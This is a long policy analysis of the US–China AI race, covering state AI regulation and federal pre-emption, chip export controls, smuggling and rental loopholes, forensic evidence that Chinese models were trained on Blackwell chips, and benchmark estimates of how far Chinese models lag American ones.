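State AI rules have led to calls for federal pre-emption, in which Congress overrides state law. In 2025 OpenAI told the White House that a "patchwork" of state rules could undermine American leadership, and Google asked for a single national framework for frontier models, according to Abiri. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in May 2025, but it did not become law. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reported that Senator Ted Cruz, who supported light regulation, argued in September that beating China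 should come before regulating AI. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation days before Hochul signed the first RAISE Act, according to the National Law Review.

The case for one national rule is stronger for frontier models than for most products. A company trains a single model for the whole country, so the strictest state can in effect set the rule everywhere. A legislature elected by one state then influences the pace of an international contest. Separate deadlines, forms and regulators also raise costs without making the models safer.

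But pre-emption only removes duplication if Congress replaces the state laws with a federal standard. A moratorium alone would remove the protections as well as the paperwork. Alexander notes that a federal bill proposed by the policy analyst Dean Ball would override the states while keeping much the same duties. The duplication is also modest so far for frontier developers. One framework can satisfy both California and New York, and a company that reports incidents within New York's 72-hour deadline will also meet California's 15-day deadline. New York's office can also accept federal law or guidance in place of its own standard for incident reports, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*.

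### How much regulation slows innovation

Gilad Abiri attacks the premise that rules slow developers enough to matter. He calls it the "low drag assumption", and his evidence comes mostly from outside AI:

- Britain's financial regulator ran a "sandbox" in which firms tested new products under supervision. It cut the time to authorisation by 40%, and firms that completed it attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers.
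- The FDA's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to 9.9 months in the latest period. The reform and its successors gave the agency more resources and fixed deadlines.
- A review of 58 international studies found that environmental rules tend to encourage innovation. Abiri credits California's mandate for zero-emission vehicles with helping to create Tesla.
- IBM reported that common standards for recording where data came from cut the time it needed to clear data for use by about 60%.

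These cases support a narrower claim than Abiri's. The drug figures show that a well-funded regulator works faster than a poorly funded one, but not how fast drugs would reach patients without any review. A review of 9.9 months would be longer than the whole American lead in models, which helps explain why David Sacks objects to an "FDA for AI", although a hold on release need not set a laboratory's capabilities back by that much. Firms that complete a regulator's sandbox may have been better firms to begin with. IBM described its own internal programme, which no law required. Abiri also presents a survey of institutional investors as early evidence from AI regulation, but the investors were discussing digital assets.

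Abiri is more persuasive about Europe's weak technology sector, which opponents of regulation often cite as a warning. He draws on the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who blames shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets far more than digital regulation. She accepts that such regulation has real costs, especially for small firms.

Abiri also gives an example of costly regulation, the Dodd-Frank Act, which the United States passed after the 2008 financial crisis. It raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. Nine in ten small banks said their compliance costs had gone up, and many stopped offering some mortgages or credit lines. He concludes that the design of a rule matters far more than the choice to have one.

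Krishnan's position is close to Abiri's. He argues that people should consider each AI safety rule and its purpose, rather than being for or against regulation in general. He thinks transparency, whistleblower protection and testing before release can help, and that most current proposals do not yet threaten to bring EU-style regulation to the United States. The two differ mainly on the burden of proof. Krishnan would reject a rule until its benefit is visible, because rules are hard to repeal, while Abiri would keep a safeguard until someone shows that it would lose the country its lead.

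### What else the race argument is used for

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors examined how American technology companies use the race with China in lobbying, and one of the four summarises the results in Transformer. Companies have cited the race to argue both for and against export controls, and to campaign for military contracts, data centres and government purchases of AI. OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times and refers to it in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data. As early as 2017, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public money. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

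Supporters of regulation also use the argument. Abiri reports that Anthropic, in its submission, asked the government to remove "regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment" and warned that an energy shortage could drive developers abroad.

Companies also change their position when the politics change. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* says that Altman called regulation "essential" before Congress in 2023 and was lobbying against a minor safety provision fifteen months later. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington people can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done.

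Rendall and colleagues compare this lobbying to past cases in which groups with privileged information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. These cases are a good reason to distrust an unsupported claim that a particular rule would give China the lead, but they don't help calculate how much the rule would slow the companies down. The companies know best how many days a safety test takes, and an estimate from them that included the working would be more useful than Alexander's guesses.

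### Rules that may protect a lead

So far, every rule has counted as a disadvantage for the leader. Some rules could instead lengthen the lead, by denying the rival something or by preventing a longer interruption later.

SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased model weights from being altered or stolen. Alexander calls it the strictest existing AI cybersecurity rule and says that a data centre built to contain a dangerous AI will also keep out Chinese spies. Krishnan replies that companies already guard their weights because they are worth billions, and that theft does not currently seem to be driving Chinese progress.

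A company's own interest may still be too weak a motive for it to protect its models well. If a rival steals one American company's best model, the other American companies also lose their lead over that rival, and the company that chose its level of security does not bear their loss. Harm to others is an ordinary reason for regulation. Requiring developers to describe their security is a mild remedy, because a developer with poor protection can comply by describing it. The EU's act goes further and requires adequate protection for models with systemic risk. Very strong security would cost far more than complying with either rule.

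Chips that report their location could more easily offset any harm they do to the American lead. Alexander expects such a scheme to make smuggling harder. Since the lead depends on the ratio between the two countries' compute, a rule that adds 1% to American training costs leaves the lead unchanged if it also lowers China's compute by 1%.

Finally, people who fear heavy rules have a reason to want light ones that make a disaster less likely. Alexander fears that even a small disaster, such as a faulty AI inserting malicious code and bringing down a few websites, could set off a reaction like the one in aviation after the attacks of 11 September. Krishnan uses aviation to warn against regulation, but the harsh aviation rules came after the attacks.

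Suppose there is a 10% chance of an accident that would lead Congress to stop training for six months. A rule that halves the chance saves an average of nine days (5% of six months), while a 1% rise in training costs uses up two or three days. If the rule lowers the chance only from 10% to 9%, it saves less than two days and roughly breaks even at best. The benefit depends on whether published frameworks and incident reports prevent accidents, which is hard to judge because SB 53 has been in force for less than a year.

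## How chip controls limit a rival's computing power, and where they leak

Export controls affect the rival's side of the compute ratio, while safety rules affect the leader's. Each halving of the rival's compute adds 3.6 to 7.2 months to the lead, according to the formula in the first section. The controls' actual effect depends on how many American chips Chinese companies still buy, smuggle or rent.

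### From chipmaking tools to trained models

Chipmakers print circuits on silicon with light. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. The American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019, according to 80,000 Hours. Chinese factories use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines instead. To print fine details with these, a factory has to expose the same layer several times, which is slow and lowers the yield (the share of chips that work).

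Controls on the older machines are looser. David Feith, a former National Security Council official who wants stricter rules, told a Senate committee in June that Japanese and Dutch suppliers still sold China tools, parts and servicing. Feith (2026) also says in *AI and the American Dream* that American firms got around the rules by exporting from abroad.

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, a very fast kind that few companies can make. The United States banned sales of this memory to China in December 2024. A Chinese company could in principle design its own chip and have a foreign manufacturer such as Taiwan's TSMC make it, as Nvidia does. To prevent this, American rules presume that an advanced chip is restricted unless the manufacturer can show otherwise.

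Until November 2026 the controls mainly covered the sale of chips and did not restrict who could use them over the internet once they were installed in data centres. There is also no specific control today on the weights that a training run produces. A rule of January 2025 would have restricted some weights, but the government never enforced it and has repealed it. A Chinese developer that trains a model abroad can therefore take the weights home.

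Feith considers chipmaking machines the most important link in the supply chain. Finished chips give China compute at once, so a ban on them affects the lead within months. A ban on the machines takes longer to affect the lead, but its effect lasts longer because China could use them to make chips for years.

### The American rules since 2022

Nvidia names its chips by generation. The Hopper generation includes the H100 and H200, as well as the H800 and H20, which Nvidia adapted for China. Blackwell came next, with the B200 and B300, and then Rubin. Successive governments have mostly tried to keep the newest generation out of China, but have changed their minds about older or weaker chips.

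The controls of October 2022 were the biggest change in decades to American policy on technology exports to China, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. Nvidia responded by designing chips that fell just below the limits. A year later the Biden administration tightened the limits to cover those chips and extended the restrictions to the Middle East and to companies located abroad but headquartered in China.

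In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not replace it until November 2026. In the meantime, data centres multiplied in countries such as Singapore, where Chinese companies could rent them.

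The long delay may also have let Chinese companies buy chips outright. The Biden administration had made its restrictions on Chinese firms abroad part of the Diffusion Rule. Feith argues that when enforcement of the rule stopped, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia could apparently buy servers full of Blackwell chips that its parent in China could not. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, said that such sales need a licence. Trump officials disputed whether the gap had ever existed, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).

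Policy on sales to China itself changed direction several times. The Trump administration halted exports of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In November 2025 it decided against exporting a scaled-down version of the Blackwell chip, but in December it agreed to sales of the H200, which is stronger than the H20. The Commerce Department formally relaxed its licensing policy in January 2026 and now decides each application separately. The United States charges 25% on eligible chips, according to The Indian Express.

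### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 BIS released an interim rule that took effect three days later. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to prevent companies from using remote access to get around existing controls. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, with an exception for companies based in the United States. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved entities.

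Exporters anywhere also need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of how fast chips calculate, which equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is about a third of the cluster DeepSeek said it used to train V3, the model it released in December 2024, which had 2,048 H800s, a similar chip.

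The rule counts separate sites together if they share work over a network. A Chinese company could still rent 700 chips in each of several unconnected data centres. This would be awkward for training, because the chips need to exchange data constantly, but practical for running models for users. The rule also exempts compute used only for systems that recommend products or content.

The rule relies on data centres to check their customers. An exporter has to obtain information about those checks, including who owns or controls each customer. If the data centre refuses to provide this information, the government presumes that the exporter knew of the restricted use. The rule can also cover chips already abroad, because a data centre that later starts to provide restricted access needs authorisation, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.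 Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they may face restrictions on future exports.

BIS also claims that the older rules already covered some rentals, such as those where a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's compute. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's assertions about past deployments "contestable". Operators who believed they were renting legally may now have to decide whether to report themselves.

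On 17 November, the day after the rule's release, Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion of them in the quarter that ended in October, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned five days before the announcement over an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation for diverting chips to China. The board reinstated him on 23 November, and the government put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist that week.

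### How much more compute the United States has

Figures for the American advantage in computing power range from 11 times to more than 100 times, largely because they compare different things. The figure of 16 times compares the total compute each country has. The larger figures compare the compute produced in a year, and some cover only Nvidia and Huawei, China's leading chip designer. "American" production means chips that American companies design, although TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan.

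| What is compared | American advantage | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| All AI compute each country has | about 16 times | 80,000 Hours |
| AI compute each country makes | about 50 times | 80,000 Hours |
| American output and Huawei's, 2026 | 43 to 111 times | Institute for Progress, cited by Feith |
| Nvidia's output and Huawei's, 2026 | 25 times (Huawei at 4%) | An analysis of both companies' product plans, cited by Anthropic |
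| Nvidia's output and Huawei's, 2027 | 50 times (Huawei at 2%) | The same analysis |

The last two rows appear in *2028* (2026), an essay by Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers. They are probably based on the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025). Feith cites the council's work for a related estimate that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Forecasts based on product plans assume that both companies deliver on time.

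The third row is based on an estimate that American companies will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s in 2026 and Huawei between 62,000 and 160,000. Other analysts' estimates are similar. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Please Do Not Sell B30A Chips to China* reproduces a summary of five estimates, in which Huawei's output is 1% to 4% of American output in 2025 and 1% to 2% in 2026.

The gap between 16 and 50 is roughly what one would expect from China's use of American chips. 80,000 Hours reports that these chips will supply about two-thirds of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. Suppose that China makes 1 unit of compute and American companies make 50. If two-thirds of China's compute is American, China has 3 units, 2 of them American, which leaves the United States with 48, or 16 times as much. The match is partly luck, since the calculation ignores chips from earlier years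 and those that American companies sell to other countries.

If China had only its own chips, the ratio would be about 50. At 12 months for each tenfold difference in compute, the United States would lead by 20 months instead of 14, so the American chips that reach Chinese developers by all routes shorten the US lead by about six months.

According to Anthropic, one study puts the total advantage at only about 11 times even if Washington tightens the controls. On the same assumption, that ratio gives a lead of twelve and a half months, about two months less than a ratio of 16 would. The lead grows with the logarithm of the ratio, so uncertainty about the ratio matters less than it first appears.

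### What different export policies would do

In late 2025 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated how much compute the United States and China would each add in 2026 under different export policies. It mainly considered the B30A, a scaled-down Blackwell chip that Nvidia was rumoured to be planning for China. With no exports and no smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China. If Nvidia sold the B30A to China, the United States would add less than 4 times as much. If other American companies also sold comparable chips, China could add 1.1 times as much as the United States.

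Weaker chips make so much difference because a buyer can use more of them. The institute estimated that a training cluster of B30As would cost about 20% more than one of B300s with the same peak performance and memory bandwidth, and that Chinese subsidies could easily cover the extra cost. On these figures, limiting the performance of each chip does little without also limiting how many China can buy.

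| Case for 2026 | American compute added per unit added by China | Lead if the ratio lasts, at 12 months per tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| No exports or smuggling | 31 | 18 months |
| Smuggling triples China's supply | about 10 | 12 months |
| Sales of the B30A | under 4 | under 7 months |
| Open sales, in the figures Alexander uses | 1.7 | 3 months |
| Sales of the B30A and all comparable chips | 0.9 | China ahead by about two weeks |

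The second row illustrates how smuggling would change the first, dividing 31 by 3 to get about 10. The last column shows how many months the lead would settle at if the same ratio continued for several years. The lead would not reach that level immediately, because each country also has the chips it acquired earlier.

Freifeld reported for Reuters that the median of the institute's nine scenarios was also about a fourfold advantage, with only a small amount of B30A exports. The forecasts depend on how many chips China would order, which nobody could know in advance, and assume that Beijing would let its companies buy them.

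### Legal sales

The administration refused the B30A and approved the H200, so none of these scenarios happened exactly. The main issue then became how many H200s would be sold. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that a few hundred thousand would matter far less than several million, and cited an Institute for Progress estimate that China would buy more than two million in a year if it could. Developers need that many chips for research as well as training, and research used most of OpenAI's compute in 2024.

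From December 2025 to May 2026, the Commerce Department approved the sale of about 880,000 chips to Chinese buyers, mainly Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. The Pentagon has linked some of the buyers to the Chinese military, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026).

Far fewer seem to have reached Chinese data centres. China had received no H200s as of April, according to Feith, and Beijing later withheld approval for large imports. The Indian Express cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland. That number seems too high given the $2.4 billion in sales that Nvidia reported for the quarter, which would cover only 80,000 chips if an H200 sells for $30,000. Nvidia may have booked most of the Hong Kong stock in other quarters or not booked it yet, or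 the report may be wrong.

Chinese companies also buy graphics cards, which Nvidia sells mainly for games and design. They bought more than a million for AI in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours. Most of these cards fall just below the export limits. They usually have less memory and slower connections than data-centre chips, so a million of them do not equal a million H200s. They are better suited to running models than to training large ones. Nobody in this debate seems to have published an estimate of how much compute they add.

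### Smuggling

Feith cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median, about 660,000, would be a third of China's total compute. The range is too wide to show whether smuggling is a minor problem or China's largest source of advanced chips.

Court cases show companies in third countries ordering servers, giving false information about who will use them, and sending them on to China. In one case, smugglers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. The largest case began in March 2026, when prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme. *5G CATS* (2026) reports that in October police arrested the owner of a Californian server business over an alleged $300 million in shipments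 through Malaysia and Singapore.

Together with the relabelling case, in which the network moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth of chips, these cases come to about $3 billion. At $30,000 a chip, that is about 100,000 chips, well below the median estimate. Investigators may have found only a small part of the trade, or the estimate may be too high.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang said for years that there was no evidence of chip smuggling to China. On 1 December 2026 he told House committees that some American AI chips had been diverted, according to the Democratic congressman Gregory Meeks in WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling* reports that two days later he acknowledged to the Senate that smugglers were bringing computers with Nvidia's restricted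 chips into China. He maintained that Nvidia had never sold chips to customers it believed would divert them.

Enforcement in transit countries seems to help. Malaysia began requiring permits for AI chip exports after Washington threatened to restrict shipments to the country. Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours. This is the clearest sign that a simple measure can disrupt the trade, but import statistics include only declared shipments. Some of the traffic may have moved to other countries, and some buyers may have rented the same servers where they were instead of importing them.

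Investigators needed months or years to reconstruct the cases above from shipping and payment records, because the chips did not report their location. Nvidia has built software that can check which country a chip is in, but offered it only as an option and opposed the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require such checks. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would make the tool compulsory for some overseas data centres that specialise in AI. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Congress may include the bill in the defence act it is expected to pass in December.

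### Renting chips abroad

80,000 Hours considers rental the biggest leak in the chip controls. Tencent has a deal to rent top chips from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, uses a cluster in Norway. Most of the rented compute is in Southeast Asia. In the Malaysian state of Johor, Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of data-centre capacity, according to an S&P Global report cited by The Korea Times. That capacity includes ordinary cloud services as well as AI, so the figure doesn't measure how much of China's AI compute is there.

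The Wall Street Journal reported that installers in Malaysia were preparing about 36,000 Blackwell chips for ByteDance's use, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. Smaller companies also rent chips abroad. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 15 hard drives of training data each, because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to return with a finished model. At eight chips per server, that would be 2,400 chips, more than three times the new limit if they were H100s.

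Before the November rule, a Chinese company could often rent computing power without breaking the law. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", which suggests Chinese companies expect it to matter. Its effect will depend on licensing decisions and on whether data-centre operators can find out who is behind a customer. There is no evidence on either yet, since operators have until February to apply.

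### Traces of Blackwell in Chinese models

Until November 2026, claims that Chinese developers used Blackwell chips came from officials and press reports. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, then published technical evidence in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. The study examines weights that Chinese companies have released for download, and it depends on how developers start a training run:

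1. Before training, a program fills the model's weights with numbers that look random. It calculates them from a starting number, the seed, so the same seed always gives the same sequence.
2. The chip divides this work among its processor cores. Hopper chips have 132 cores, the B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300, also Blackwell chips, have 152.
3. The number of cores affects where each number ends up in the model. The same seed therefore leaves a different pattern on each type of chip.
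4. Training changes most of the numbers but not all. Weights for a word or symbol that never appears in the training data can keep their original values.
5. The researchers collect the surviving values and search for the seed and number of cores that reproduce them.

Six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group match Nvidia's Blackwell chips, while earlier models from the same companies match its Hopper chips. The search covered about 6 trillion combinations, so some would look like matches by chance. The strongest of these chance matches should reach about 8 sigma, a measure of distance from ordinary random variation. The strongest evidence for the six models ranges from 49 to 1,385 sigma.

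The researchers also repeated the process on real chips. According to the Russian article *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), a B300 exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's weights, while an H100 reproduced none. The result was reversed for the older DeepSeek-V3. For 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, the method's results matched the disclosures every time.

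This is strong evidence about which chips created the initial weights, but weaker evidence about which chips trained the models, because a company could start a model on one set of chips and train it on another. The only alternative the researchers found was a specially configured AMD chip, which also needs a licence for export to China. They ruled it out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and think it very unlikely for the other models. The study can't show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* notes that renting Blackwells abroad appeared to be legal at the time.

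The estimates of how many chips the companies used are much less certain. The study puts each training run at roughly 500 to 3,000 Blackwells for two to three months, and its best estimates for five models total 6,600 to 9,250 chips. The Russian article gives a total of 12,000. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) reports that the researchers were not confident in these numbers.

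Even so, controls that stop 95% of the flow of chips may still let through enough to train one good model. If 3,000 chips are enough for the final training of a leading Chinese model, the 36,000 reported for ByteDance in Malaysia could handle twelve such runs at once. The controls are more likely to restrict the experiments that precede final training and the number of people who can use the model, because running those experiments and serving many users both take far more chips.

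The newest models the study could analyse from five Chinese companies (Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun) still match Nvidia's Hopper chips. Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on specialised AI chips, and the study found no trace of Nvidia hardware in it.

### Whether the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Huang argues that chip sales would hold back China's own industry as well as keep Chinese developers on American technology. "Shielding Chinese chip makers from U.S. competition only strengthens them abroad," he told investors in 2025. On this argument, American competition would leave Huawei with less money and fewer customers. He accepts some limits for national security, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026). People outside the chip industry make the same case. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on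 AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) predicts that shortages will make China develop its own capacity more effectively.

Huawei executives have acknowledged that American policy influenced China's push for its own chips, according to Tech Policy Press. Chinese companies increasingly design software and networks for domestic hardware, a practice that could outlast the controls. Dossier's *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry* reports that Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, says he leads a network of more than 2,000 companies that aims to make China over 70% self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

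However, rising revenue doesn't show that the controls caused the growth. China began investing heavily in chipmaking years before 2022. Feith notes that China also came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric cars without comparable American controls. The Chinese government might have supported Huawei just as strongly if Nvidia had been free to sell there.

The investments have not brought Huawei close to Nvidia either. Its latest chip, the Ascend 950PR, still performs worse than Nvidia's H100 from 2022, according to Feith. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* says that Chinese manufacturers have to use older tools, which makes producing AI chips highly inefficient. Low yields are a plausible reason, since repeated exposures create more chances for mistakes. But Chinese companies rarely disclose their yields, so estimates of output are more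 informative than claims about any one factory.

Memory also limits how many AI chips Huawei can make. Only about 16% of its AI chips in 2026 use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, according to 80,000 Hours. The rest rely on stockpiles, smuggled parts or slower substitutes. If the stockpiles run out before Chinese memory production grows, Huawei could have plenty of processors and still be unable to finish its chips. New orders and government money can't quickly fix a memory shortage.

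Huang's argument is about demand, but Huawei's main problem at present is supply. Sales of Nvidia chips would hurt Huawei only if they took customers it could otherwise supply. According to Anthropic, an executive at a large Chinese cloud company dismissed the concern that importing American chips would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency.

Beijing seems less sure. It told AI companies to hold off buying H200s to protect the domestic industry. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a split between Chinese commentators who want to buy the best chips available so that AI development doesn't fall behind and others who would rather rely on domestic chips. Beijing's caution supports Huang's view that competition would weaken Huawei, but it also undermines his remedy, because the Chinese government can reserve customers for Huawei whatever Washington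 allows.

A rough calculation suggests that, in the short term, China would have less compute under the controls than with unlimited sales, even if all of Huawei's production were due to the controls. Suppose that an H200 is worth only a quarter of a B300. The two million H200s that China might buy without restrictions would then equal 500,000 B300s, three times the highest estimate of Huawei's output in 2026.

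The calculation does not settle how the controls will affect China over ten years. If they lead China to develop its own EUV machines by the mid-2030s, it could make advanced chips in quantities that no export rule would affect. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* predicts that the controls will not hold back Chinese innovation in the long run, and cites Huawei's experience after the United States cut off its supplies in 2019. People who expect the decisive period in AI to come within a few years will give these long-run effects less weight than those who expect a long contest.

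Huang's objection applies less to controls on chipmaking machines than to controls on chips, because machine controls reduce China's ability to make a substitute as well as giving it a reason to try. ITIF (2025), an American technology think tank, opposes broad chip bans but supports joint restrictions with Japan and the Netherlands on the most advanced chipmaking equipment. Feith goes further and supports the MATCH Act, a bill that would press both countries to align their rules with American ones and, if they refused, restrict foreign machines that use American technology.

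## How far behind Chinese models are, and how much of that is due to controls

If chip controls work, Chinese developers reach each level of capability later than they would have without the controls. Researchers can measure how far behind Chinese models are, although published figures range from a few weeks to about a year. They can only estimate how far behind the models would have been without the controls.

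### Ways to measure a gap

A backward-looking gap is the time since the leader had the score that the follower has now. A forward-looking gap is the time from the release of the leader's best model until the follower matches it, which usually has to be forecast. A score gap is the difference between their results on the same tests. If both sides improved at the same steady rate, the two time gaps would be equal and none of the three would change. But progress comes in jumps, because each developer releases a model only every few weeks or months.

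Different measures can give very different lags for the same model, as they do for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026. The newsletter writer scaling01 (2026) calculated its lag in several ways in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, mostly using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score.

| Measure of Kimi K3's lag | Result |
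|---|---|
| Backward, from the American models just above and below it | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Backward, from trend lines for each country's best models | 6.1 months |
| Forward, to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | 11 months |
| Difference in score from Mythos Preview | 5.5 points |
| Backward, on a different index (Artificial Analysis) | 1.2 to 1.6 months |

K3's preliminary score of about 155.5 falls between those of two models that OpenAI released on 5 February and 5 March, which gives the figures in the first row. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected partners in April, has an estimated score of 161. Mythos doesn't affect the first row, because K3 scores well below it, but the forward-looking gap depends entirely on it. If Chinese models keep improving at their past rate, they will reach 161 in March 2027, eleven months after Mythos's release, with a 90% range of about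 nine to fourteen months.

How long it takes to gain 5.5 points also depends on the developer's rate of progress. Moonshot has been gaining about 14 points a year and would need five months, while Anthropic, at 25 points a year, would need less than three. The last row is much lower because Artificial Analysis gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, which scaling01 thinks developers can easily target in training.

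The forward-looking gap, meaning how long Chinese models will take to catch up, is the most relevant to a government worried about one particular capability, such as Mythos's skill at attacking computer systems. It is also the least certain, and nearly all published figures measure the backward-looking gap.

### The published measurements

Epoch AI builds its index with item response theory, a method from school testing. It treats models as students and tests as exam questions, and uses the results to estimate the models' capability and the tests' difficulty. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a simpler version. CAISI (2026) sets the chance that a model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ at 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)), and gives equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI used the same approach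 to assess a model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models on 70 tests of narrow cyber skills. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, used METR's data on the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that models can complete with a 50% success rate. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, from Tom's Hardware, describes Mozilla's result. The most recent figure comes from another Tom's Hardware article, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

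| Date | Models behind the frontier | Tests | Backward-looking gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to late 2025 | Best Chinese models | Epoch's index | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| Since January 2026 | Best open-weight models | Epoch's index | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | About 8 months | CAISI |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | CAISI's overall score | About 6 months | CAISI |
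| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months | AISI, cited by Clark |
| September 2026 | Best open-weight models | Length of tasks | 4.4 months | Mozilla, cited by Tom's Hardware |
| Late 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Epoch's comparison with Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch, cited by Tom's Hardware |

The 80,000 Hours figure of six and a half months falls in the middle of this range. Two of the rows compare open-weight models with closed ones rather than China with the United States. Open-weight models and Chinese models overlap heavily, because Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models, but the two groups are not identical.

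Epoch also puts the average open-weight gap at 8 points, which it compares to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those models more than eight months apart. Open-weight developers were therefore four months behind by the backward-looking measure, but more than eight months behind by the time OpenAI took to gain the same number of points.

The estimated gap between DeepSeek V4 and American models depended on who chose the tests. By DeepSeek's figures, V4 was about as capable as American models that were two months old. CAISI found it similar to GPT-5, which was eight months old. On a public set of science questions, V4 scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or not, so unpublished tests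 are better evidence. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, so it may have an interest in finding a long American lead. But it committed to its tests before it had the results, and it published its method.

The gap seems to be shorter in cyber, and shrinking. AISI measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, but later found GLM-5.2 closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released 4.3 months earlier. CAISI also matched those two models on cyber, though it put GLM-5.2 six months behind overall. According to Clark, the gap is somewhat longer when models have to carry out long attacks on simulated networks.

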